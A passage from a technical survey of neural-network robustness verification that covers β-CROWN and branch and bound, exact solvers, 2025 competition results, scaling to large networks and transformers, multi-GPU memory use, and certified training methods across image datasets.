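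The order of the splits matters. If the verifier had split z₂ first, it would later have reached the case where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0. No input in the square satisfies both conditions, because z₁ ≥ 0 means that x₁ is at least 2x₂, which makes z₂ positive. But plain CROWN only sets h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = 0 and then minimises −2z₁ over the whole square, which gives −2. The verifier has no neurons left to split, so it can't resolve this case.

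Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete for this reason. They restored completeness by calling a linear programming solver when the fast method could make no further progress.

The solution of Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN, puts the split conditions into the bound itself. In the impossible case, the margin is −2z₁. Since z₂ is negative there, adding βz₂ with any β ≥ 0 can only lower the value, so

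margin ≥ −2z₁ + βz₂.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is −2x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₁ − x₂ = 3x₂, which is at least 6 in the square, so the case is closed without a linear program. The β values are Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to build a constraint into the quantity being minimised. Each split neuron has its own β, which the verifier optimises together with the slopes. As with α, every permitted value gives a sound bound. If no input satisfies the conditions of a case, the bound can rise without limit, which is how the verifier detects such cases. Wang and colleagues proved that combining this method with branch and bound is sound and complete.

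They also report results for a CIFAR-10 network called Base, with 100 tasks and a limit of one hour for each.

| Source of the bounds | Rule for choosing splits | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN (Xu and colleagues) | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

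The figures for the older methods come from their own developers, so the hardware may differ, but the pattern is still clear. The linear programming verifier took over two seconds per branch and β-CROWN took less than a thousandth of a second, so β-CROWN could examine about 500 times as many branches. Switching the splitting rule from BaBSR to FSB also roughly halved the time. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound, while FSB takes the most promising candidates and tests them with real bound calculations.

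A verifier that runs out of time still has a valid lower bound, which is the lowest of the bounds for its remaining cases. Wang and colleagues ran their method with a time limit on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, and verified 69.9% of 1,000 test images in about 100 seconds per image. CROWN alone verified 16.0%, in under a second per image. An attack showed that no verifier could verify more than 84.2%, so about 14% of the images remained undecided.

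### Exact solvers

Older complete verifiers hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, each unstable ReLU gets an extra variable d that must be either 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d and h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The constraints force h = z if d = 1 and h = 0 if d = 0. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a common variant that uses one large constant instead of separate limits. In principle, the solver finds the exact minimum of the margin. Problems of this type are NP-hard, whereas linear programs without 0-or-1 variables can be solved in polynomial time.

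Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 turns the exact formulation back into the triangle relaxation, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out. A stable ReLU needs no d, so limits tight enough to show that a ReLU is stable make the problem smaller before the solver starts. The verifier MIPVerify therefore computes rough limits first, then computes tighter ones only where they could still simplify the problem. It also rounds its interval limits outward to guard against rounding error, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

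Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search over which neurons are active with a check of the linear constraints that each choice implies. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, and NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, both belong to this family. NeuralSAT stores combinations of neuron states that it has found to be impossible. In the example at ε = 2, it could record that h₁ can't be active while h₂ is inactive, and would not need to examine that combination again. On a large network, one such record can rule out a whole branch of the search.

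These families are more alike than their names suggest. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites a claim by Bunel and co-authors that both SMT and mixed-integer methods are special cases of branch and bound. Current tools also combine them. For the small MNIST network above, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time budget on mixed-integer programming to tighten the hidden neurons' limits before they began splitting. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, along with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation without excluding any real input.

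### Where the cost comes from

The number of unstable ReLUs determines how many sign combinations a verifier might have to check in the worst case. With 20 there are about a million, and with 300 more than 10⁹⁰. A verifier with good bounds never checks them all, because proving a case early also settles every case that would have split from it. The neuron count alone is a poor guide to how many branches a verifier will need. On another CIFAR-10 network, called Deep, the FSB version of β-CROWN needed 41 branches on average, compared with 208,018 on Base.

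Depth makes the bounds looser. Each relaxation adds error, which widens the limits in the next layer. Wider limits make more neurons unstable and widen the gap at each unstable neuron. With limits of −1 and 5, the upper line is at most 0.83 too high, but with −4 and 8 it can be 2.67 too high. This error can grow quickly. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's limits with plain intervals in MNIST networks at ε = 0.02, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons. With six layers, they moved by up to 792, which makes them useless.

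At a fixed ε, every additional pixel adds its own |aᵢ| to the amount that a linear formula can change, so an image with more pixels tends to have more unstable neurons. A high input dimension also makes it impractical to split the input set itself into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, while halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on neurons instead.

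For a network with m layers of n neurons, the running time of CROWN's backward calculation grows with m²n³, because every hidden neuron needs its own limits. To bound a layer of n neurons, the verifier carries n rows of coefficients back through the network at once, and branch and bound multiplies the number of rows by the number of cases in the batch.

Optimised slopes increase memory use. If every hidden neuron had its own slopes for all the unstable neurons before it, the number of slopes would grow with m²n². Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which reduces the growth to m²n. Even so, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes take up far more memory than the network's weights during branch and bound.

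## What happens to verification as networks and images grow

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of whether a verifier can finish. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN decided every instance on a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third of the instances undecided on two networks with about 70,000 parameters each. The outcome depends more on how many input values may change, how far they may change, and which operations the network uses.

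### Solved shares in 2025

The table shows the results Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on six image benchmarks. The tool was the strongest in that year's competition and gave no wrong answers. The CORA benchmark is the closest to MNIST scale, since a third of its networks classify MNIST digits. A dash means the competition's overview gives no value.

| Benchmark | Parameters | ε | Time limit | Instances | Proved | Violated | Solved |
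|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | – | – | 180 | 22 | 131 | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 levels | up to 480 s | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | – | 100 s | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | – | 100 s | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | – | 20 min on average | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
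| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 | 100 s | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

The last column counts both proofs and counterexamples, and counterexamples are often much easier to find. Excluding the violated instances, α,β-CROWN proved 45% of the instances for CORA, 58% for CIFAR-100, 85% for TinyImageNet and all 17 for VGG16. On these four benchmarks, the share of proofs rises as the images get larger.

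The benchmarks in the table differ in more than size, so a trend across its rows is weak evidence about the effect of size and doesn't mean that large images are easier. A third of the CORA networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to help a verifier, while the CIFAR-100 benchmark's networks were trained with CROWN's bounds. Each benchmark also has its own filter and its own ε, and the table only shows what a good verifier finished on the instances that people chose to submit.

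On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances and left the other two undecided. Nine instances use the smallest radius, presumably one brightness level out of 255, and at least seven of them have counterexamples because only two instances were undecided overall. The main obstacle was the networks' lack of robustness, since a better verifier could have proved at most two instances.

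### The gap between tools

As networks and images grow, the differences between tools become clearer than the differences between benchmarks. The next table shows the share of instances that each tool solved. CORA is the name of both a verifier and a benchmark that the verifier's developers proposed.

| Tool | CORA | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | VGG16 | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
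| α,β-CROWN | 85.0% | 64.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 84.4% | 56.0% | 76.5% | – | 33.5% |
| PyRAT | 82.2% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| CORA | 79.4% | 5.0% | 2.5% | – | – |
| NNV | 42.2% | disputed | 0.5% | 5.6% | – |
| nnenum | 12.8% | – | – | 83.3% | – |

On the small networks, the first four tools are within six percentage points of each other, but on CIFAR-100 they range from 5% to 64.5%. A comparison on MNIST-sized networks alone would have missed most of this difference. Hardware alone doesn't explain the wider range, because the CORA verifier ran on a machine with a graphics card and PyRAT ran on one without.

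nnenum's row seems to go the wrong way, with 12.8% on the small networks and 83.3% on VGG16. Most of the CORA instances have counterexamples, and nnenum found only four of them. It proved 19 instances there, just three fewer than α,β-CROWN, so its low score comes mainly from a weak search for errors.

NNV's CIFAR-100 result should be read with more caution. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, which would be by far the best result of any tool. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 instances in the same benchmark, and NNV left only ten unanswered, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs contradict a counterexample. The organisers penalised exactly 19 when they allowed a small rounding tolerance. NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which could explain this pattern, but Kaulen and colleagues don't record where NNV used it.

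### Why parameters mislead

Most of VGG16's 138 million parameters are in its first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons and about 103 million weights. Its first convolutional layer has only 1,792 parameters, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image, but it has 3.2 million neurons. A verifier has to bound every neuron, so the convolutional layer can take more computation despite having far fewer parameters.

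The specifications matter even more. Some of the VGG16 instances allow only one input value to change. Each neuron in the first layer looks at a patch of 3×3 pixels, so that change can reach at most nine positions in each of the layer's 64 channels, or 576 of its 3.2 million neurons. The other neurons in the layer keep their original values and need no relaxation. The affected area grows from layer to layer.

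The last step of the bound also becomes easier, because the verifier subtracts a single term ε|aᵢ| instead of 150,528 of them.

α,β-CROWN did settle all 18 VGG16 instances, including those in which every value could change. However, the competition's overview gives neither ε nor the number of changed values for each of the 17 proofs. They are real proofs about a large network, but nobody should read them as 17 proofs of ordinary local robustness on ImageNet.

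Other large networks in the competition have very few inputs:

- The cGAN benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. Three tools solved all 21 instances.
- The largest two-level lattice networks have 67 million parameters and two inputs. Five tools solved all 32 instances.
- The NN4Sys networks for computer systems have up to 37 million parameters and at most 308 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances.

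With two or five inputs, a verifier can split the input set itself, as with ACAS Xu.

Verifiers can also fail to reach an answer on small networks. The ReluSplitter networks have between 13,000 and 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of their instances, and the next best tool, PyRAT, solved 35%. PyRAT also solved only 59% of the SAT ReLU instances, where no network has more than 35,000 parameters. Both benchmarks were built to be difficult or to test verifiers, so neither is typical.

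MetaRoom shows that the size of the perturbation affects verification. Its networks classify indoor scenes and have up to 7.4 million parameters, more than the CIFAR-100 networks. Every pixel may change, but only within the range produced by very small camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from different patches through attention. For each pair of patches, it multiplies numbers computed from one patch (the query) by numbers computed from the other (the key) and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for a patch is a weighted average of a third set of numbers (the values) computed from all the patches.

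Every step of this causes trouble for linear bounds. In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies a changing number by a fixed weight, which is a linear operation. In attention, both factors depend on the image. If x is at least lₓ and y is at least l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

The error of this bound is (x − lₓ)(y − l_y), whose maximum is the width of x's interval times the width of y's. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the largest error, whereas doubling both limits of an unstable ReLU doubles the gap at its kink.

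Splitting also helps less with products than with ReLUs. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier fixes the sign of its input, but a product stays nonlinear however finely the verifier splits the ranges of its factors, so each split reduces the error without removing it. α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB, a method for branching on such functions.

Softmax adds exponentials and a division. For two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is

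e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

If the scores s₁ and s₂ both lie between −1 and 1, the weight e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range of 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. The range is too wide because this method ignores the fact that s₁ has the same value in both places. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) restores the exact range in this example, so the tightness of the bounds can depend heavily on how a tool expresses the function before computing them.

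The weighted average can lose information in the same way. Suppose two patches both have the value 10. Their weighted average is 10 whatever the weights are. But if the verifier bounds each weight between 0.12 and 0.88 without requiring the weights to add up to 1, it computes a range of 2.4 to 17.6 for the average.

Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Both depend on the image, so this is another division by a changing number. If the numerator lies between 1 and 2 and the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, bounding them separately gives a quotient anywhere from 1 to 20. The upper bound grows without limit as the lowest possible standard deviation approaches zero. Batch normalisation avoids this because it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation after training, which makes it a linear function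 that the verifier handles exactly.

The competition's transformers use batch normalisation for this reason, among other simplifications. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads each. Their accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images is 59.78% and 62.21%. The first cuts each 32×32 image into four patches, which gives 16 pairs of patches for each attention head, and the second cuts it into 16 patches, which gives 256 pairs. A 224×224 photograph cut into patches of 16×16 pixels has 196 patches and so 38,416 pairs.

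α,β-CROWN's 62.5% is thus a result for very small transformers at an ε of one brightness level. It still represents progress, because the benchmark's filter had already removed the easy images. Attention isn't an obstacle in every setting, either. Some of the cGAN networks contain vision transformers, and three tools solved all of their instances, but only five inputs could change.

### Memory and multiple graphics cards

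A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. Bound propagation on a graphics card has to store the network's weights, the rows of coefficients it carries back through the layers, and the adjustable slopes. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone.

In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over two cards with 48 gigabytes each. The first, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each card stores half of every weight matrix. The cards assemble the full matrix just before a layer's calculation and delete it afterwards. The arithmetic stays the same, and the bounds matched those from a single card to the last bit.

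The table shows the peak memory in megabytes with and without this technique.

| Network and method | One card | Each of two cards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons, CROWN | 3,800 | 2,527 | −34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons, CROWN | 14,759 | 9,782 | −34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons, CROWN | 16,726 | 10,232 | −39% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256, branch and bound | 1,537 | 1,541 | +0.3% |
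| CIFAR-100 ResNet-medium | 960 | 930 | −3% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-large | 4,611 | 4,642 | +0.7% |

The savings on the wide networks are less than half because each card still holds all the coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak for d layers of width h on P cards as

h²(d/P + 1 + C),

where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once and the 1 stands for the weight matrix in use. More cards shrink only the first term. The formula predicts savings of 12% to 21% for four layers on two cards, well below the measured 34%. They put the difference down to overheads in the software, so the exact percentages may not carry over to another program.

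Splitting the weights saves almost no memory on benchmark networks, because the weights are a small part of the total. The MNIST network in the table has 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its slopes take up about 1.5 gigabytes with 4,096 cases in a batch. The two-layer competition transformer has 0.3 megabytes of weights and needed 1,020 megabytes at its peak. For ResNet-large, the slopes need more than 4 gigabytes.

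Two cards completed a proof for ResNet-large, the technique's first for a convolutional competition network. A single card proved the same instance with slightly less memory, and neither run needed branching. The experiment shows that the technique works with convolutional networks, but it doesn't extend what a verifier can prove.

An early version of these experiments seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for two cards, but the two setups were processing different amounts of work because their settings differed. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin forced both onto the same workload, the advantage disappeared.

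The second technique, tensor parallelism, splits the calculation as well as the storage. It halves peak memory almost exactly, from 26,826 to 13,513 megabytes on a network with one very wide hidden layer. The results remain sound, but the bounds are looser in deeper networks. Each card works on blocks of layers, and to avoid constant communication it uses plain intervals for the neurons inside a block. With one block, the bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. The errors of up to 5.6 and 792 mentioned earlier come from the four- and six-layer networks, which have two and three blocks respectively.

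The obvious next step is to split the slopes, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave to future work. Until then, a verifier can save memory by handling fewer cases at once. Cutting the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 reduced the memory needed for the MNIST network from 1,537 megabytes to 212. Smaller batches take longer to run, however, because graphics cards get their speed from large batches.

### Faster searches

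Other recent work tries to reduce the number of cases. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses existing bounds to remove parts of the input set that can't contain a counterexample. It then tightens the bounds on hidden neurons for the remaining inputs. The team says this reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller is stable.

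Wizwand's leaderboard of published results, *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, lists a smaller speedup on a benchmark of this type. Clip-and-Verify took 84.3 seconds, 27% less than the 115.3 seconds taken by the older α,β-CROWN. The number of subproblems fell much further, from 142 million to 5.3 million, so each remaining subproblem must have taken about 20 times as long on average. Both verified the same 40 properties. These figures are second-hand, and because they concern controllers with few inputs, they don't show how much the method helps with images.

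Davis (2026) and five co-authors instead improve the choice of splits. Their lookahead method tries candidate splits and compares the results before committing to one. They show that FSB, the splitting rule that halved β-CROWN's time on the CIFAR-10 network Base, is a special case of this idea. The trial splits can also produce lemmas, which are facts the verifier can reuse. For example, if one side of a trial split turns out to be impossible, the verifier could fix that neuron's sign from then on. The team added lookahead to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and report consistent speed-ups in both.

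Compositional verification would divide the network itself. A verifier first proves that the outputs of one block of layers stay within certain limits, then assumes those limits when it checks the next block. Each proof is smaller because it covers only one block, but the limits are hard to choose. Setting a separate range for each neuron discards the relationships between neurons, the same kind of loss that made the interval bounds useless in the six-layer network above.

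### The ten-million-parameter limit

In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) survey malicious branches hidden in a network's structure, which a verifier could in principle rule out near a given input. They put the limit of formal verification at roughly ten million parameters. Above that size, they write, verifiers either time out or give bounds that are far too loose, which leaves modern image networks and all current language models effectively unverifiable. They give no measurements for the threshold, and elsewhere they say that verifiers offer promising guarantees on feed-forward networks with tens of millions of parameters.

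The claim is wrong as a rule about parameter counts. VGG16 has almost 14 times as many parameters as the limit, yet α,β-CROWN decided all of its instances. The lattice and image-generation networks also exceed the limit. The competition's transformers have less than a hundredth as many parameters as the limit, but over a third of their instances remained undecided.

The claim is more accurate as a rough description of local robustness for image classifiers. In the 2025 competition, the largest classifiers for which every pixel could change in every instance were MetaRoom's, with 7.4 million parameters, but each pixel could change only very slightly. The next largest were the CIFAR-100 networks, with up to 3.8 million parameters, where the best tool left 71 of 200 instances undecided. VGG16 was the only image classifier with more than ten million parameters, and not all of its instances let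 every pixel change. The competition hardly tests large classifiers under full-image perturbations, so it doesn't refute the pessimistic view of them.

Childress and colleagues also complain that public benchmarks rarely include networks with more than 100 million parameters, so nobody tracks or rewards progress at that size. The 2025 competition had one such network, which accounted for 18 instances, less than 1% of the total.

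## Which findings on small datasets hold on larger ones

Verifiers can prove very little about a network unless it was trained for verification. Researchers developed most of the methods for this training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of their findings hold on larger datasets, others hold only at certain perturbation radii, and the very high scores at ε = 0.3 depend on MNIST's black and white pixels.

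### Training with bounds in the loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is log(1 + Σ e^(−m)), where the sum runs over all the margins m. The loss is close to zero when all the margins are large and positive. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound that holds for every input in the allowed set, so the loss falls only when these bounds improve.

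In the two-input network from earlier, the margin at ⟨3, 4⟩ is 4, which gives a loss of 0.02. The worst input within ε = 2 has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2 on the margin, which gives a loss of 2.13. Training to reduce this last loss pushes the weights towards values for which simple intervals are enough for a proof.

Four methods cover most of the recent comparisons:

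- IBP (interval bound propagation) mixes the ordinary loss with the interval loss and shifts the weight towards the interval loss during training.
- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the last step.
- SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point it found.
- MTL-IBP adds the interval loss, multiplied by α, to the loss at an attacked input, multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the example above has a loss of 0.84.

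SABR and MTL-IBP can underestimate the worst case during training, but the final proofs are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

The newest comparison is by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They used the same seven-layer convolutional design throughout, automatically searched 300 settings for each method on each benchmark, and then checked the best networks with α,β-CROWN. The table gives clean accuracy (on unchanged images) and certified accuracy in per cent, both from the listed setting with the higher certified accuracy. The figures for ordinary training come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024).

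| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training, clean | IBP, clean / certified | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.5 | 98.5 / 94.0 | 97.9 / 93.3 | 98.8 / 93.6 | 98.7 / 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 30.8 / 22.2 | 40.6 / 28.9 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

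MTL-IBP lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on MNIST, by 11 points on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius and by 37 at the larger one. On TinyImageNet it lowers accuracy by eight points from the 48% that ordinary training reaches, so the network loses about one in six of its correct answers.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results on downscaled ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and images shrunk to 64×64. It uses CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the margins instead of the losses. At ε = 1/255, CC-IBP reached 26.4% clean and 13.6% certified accuracy, compared with 41.3% and 26.5% on TinyImageNet. Both datasets have 64×64 images, so the drop isn't due to the number of input values. Downscaled ImageNet has five times as many classes, which makes the task harder even without perturbations. The verifier also proved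 robustness for a smaller share of the correctly classified images, 51% compared with 64% on TinyImageNet.

The benefit for verification also persists, though its size varies. For networks trained only against attacks, Mao and colleagues could not verify any of the first ten images in any dataset, with 1,000 seconds for each image. Ten images were too few to show the variation that De Palma found with 500 per dataset. His attack-trained networks had a certified accuracy of 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and zero on downscaled ImageNet, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet, where the matching certified network reached 32.6%.

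The accuracies in the table are probably too high, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings using the test images, as is customary in the field. When they chose the CIFAR-10 settings again using separate validation images, the results were worse at both radii.

The rows also use very different radii (ε). An ε of 0.3 is about 76 brightness levels out of 255, while the TinyImageNet radius is one level. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) used 0.4 for MNIST. Comparing rows therefore doesn't isolate the effect of larger datasets, since researchers reduce ε as the task gets harder.

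### Tighter bounds in training

In early comparisons, training with interval bounds, the loosest in common use, produced the best certified networks. Tighter bounds should have worked better, because a loose bound penalises a network for errors that no input can cause.

One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues cite work attributing this to jumps in the loss, a lack of smoothness and high sensitivity to the weights. CROWN's fixed rule for choosing the slope α can cause such a jump. Suppose a margin is 2·ReLU(z), with z between −5 and 5. The rule sets α to 1, which gives a lower bound of −10. If a tiny change in the weights moves the lower limit of z to −5.01, the rule switches α to 0, the bound jumps to 0 and the loss falls from about 10 to 0.69. The interval bound is 0 in both cases, so the loss doesn't jump when training with intervals.

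Training can also adapt a network to the bound. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness. They replace the ReLUs near the input with a linear function, then divide the width of the best possible bounds by the width of the interval bounds. A value of 1 means the interval bounds are as tight as possible. In the earlier example, y₁ + y₂ lies in [−2, 2] but intervals give [−4, 4], so the ratio is 0.5. IBP training raises this ratio, which makes the intervals more useful but restricts what the network can learn.

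Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at small perturbation radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest propagation tightness, close to zero. This is probably because branch and bound, applied after training, can make up for loose interval bounds when the radius is small. At large radii the pattern was unclear, although all the networks had much higher tightness.

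The table above shows that the original finding depends on the radius. IBP beats the tighter CROWN-IBP by less than a point of certified accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP has five points more certified accuracy and seven points more clean accuracy. The automatic search followed the same pattern, giving the CROWN bound almost no weight by the end of training at 8/255, which turns the method back into IBP, but keeping a larger weight at 2/255.

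On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP has 0.6 points more certified accuracy but 1.3 points less clean accuracy, so neither method has a clear advantage. CROWN-IBP is a limited test of tight bounds because it uses intervals in the hidden layers, and the version used on TinyImageNet saves compute by bounding the loss directly instead of all 199 margins.

SABR and MTL-IBP do much better on TinyImageNet than either of these. They reduce the pessimism of interval training by mixing in attacks, without using tighter bounds. Pessimism seems to hurt training at small radii, but tighter relaxations have not been the most successful way to reduce it.

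### Whether training methods keep their order

The ranking of the methods follows the perturbation radius more closely than the dataset. On MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods have certified accuracies within one point of each other, with IBP nominally first in both. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP leads IBP by about nine points. CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius would therefore have been a better guide than MNIST for choosing a method for TinyImageNet.

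Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos treat differences within half a point as insignificant, since retraining with another random seed can change the result by that much. They suggest that these methods have probably reached a performance limit on MNIST. One reason may be that the remaining failures mostly involve the same hard digits, which new training methods haven't fixed. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at ε = 0.3 and found that none of the six could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been zero.

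Network design can change how methods rank, even within one dataset. SortNet is designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares it with AD-CERT, the paper's own method for ReLU networks. AD-CERT trains a network to lower the interval loss and copy the output probabilities of a teacher network trained against attacks.

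| Dataset | ε | AD-CERT, certified | SortNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.1% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.2% | 18.2% |

SortNet performs best only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Researchers who used only that benchmark would recommend SortNet, even though it is ten points behind on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best ReLU method in all five settings, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reach 30.7% on TinyImageNet by retuning MTL-IBP, so the ranking also depends on how much tuning the older methods get.

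De Palma's method CC-Dist trains a network to copy the values in the last hidden layer of an attack-trained teacher. He reports 64.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.9% on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings and got 59.8% and 23.6%. These differences of four to five points are larger than most gaps between recent methods.

On downscaled ImageNet, the computation needed for verification can also limit which networks are compared. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) compares three ways of mixing interval and attack losses. On this dataset, it used branch and bound only for networks with α of at least 0.05, and it acknowledges that this favoured Exp-IBP, one of the three.

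The benefit of learning from a teacher carries over to larger datasets. De Palma repeated each experiment six times and found that CC-Dist had higher clean and certified accuracy than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet. On downscaled ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 26.4% to 28.6% and certified accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was statistically significant.

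On MNIST, a certified network can withstand attacks slightly better than one trained with projected gradient descent, but this result does not carry over to larger datasets, where a network that is easier to verify can be easier to attack. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the best certified network of Mao and colleagues withstood attacks on 94.7% of images, compared with 93.8% for a network trained with projected gradient descent. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 28.5% for the certified network and 33.2% for the other. De Palma's certified network for downscaled ImageNet withstood attacks on 17.9% of images, compared with 25.3% for its teacher.

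Mao and colleagues also tested certified networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as stripes and changed brightness. Certified training helped a lot with some kinds of corruption and hurt with others. They report these tests only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Why MNIST allows such large changes

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). If a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5, a black pixel stays black after any change below 0.5. At ε = 0.3, rounding removes the perturbation from every pixel whose original value is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

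The dataset's mean and standard deviation are enough to show how many pixels this covers. For a pixel value p, the product p(1 − p) is zero for pure black or white and at least 0.16 for anything between 0.2 and 0.8. MNIST's training pixels have a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, so the average of the product is

0.131 − (0.308² + 0.131²) ≈ 0.019.

At most 0.019/0.16, or about 12%, of the pixels can therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold protects at least 88% of them.

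Two ReLUs per pixel can do nearly the same thing:

t(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(5x − 2)).

This function is 0 for every x up to 0.4 and 1 for every x from 0.6. If a black pixel varies between 0 and 0.3, the inner ReLU receives a negative number and the result is exactly 0. If a white pixel varies between 0.7 and 1, the result is exactly 1. All these neurons are stable, so even plain interval bounds show that no perturbation reaches the next layer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) found that the first layer of an MNIST network trained against attacks had learned thresholds of this kind by itself.

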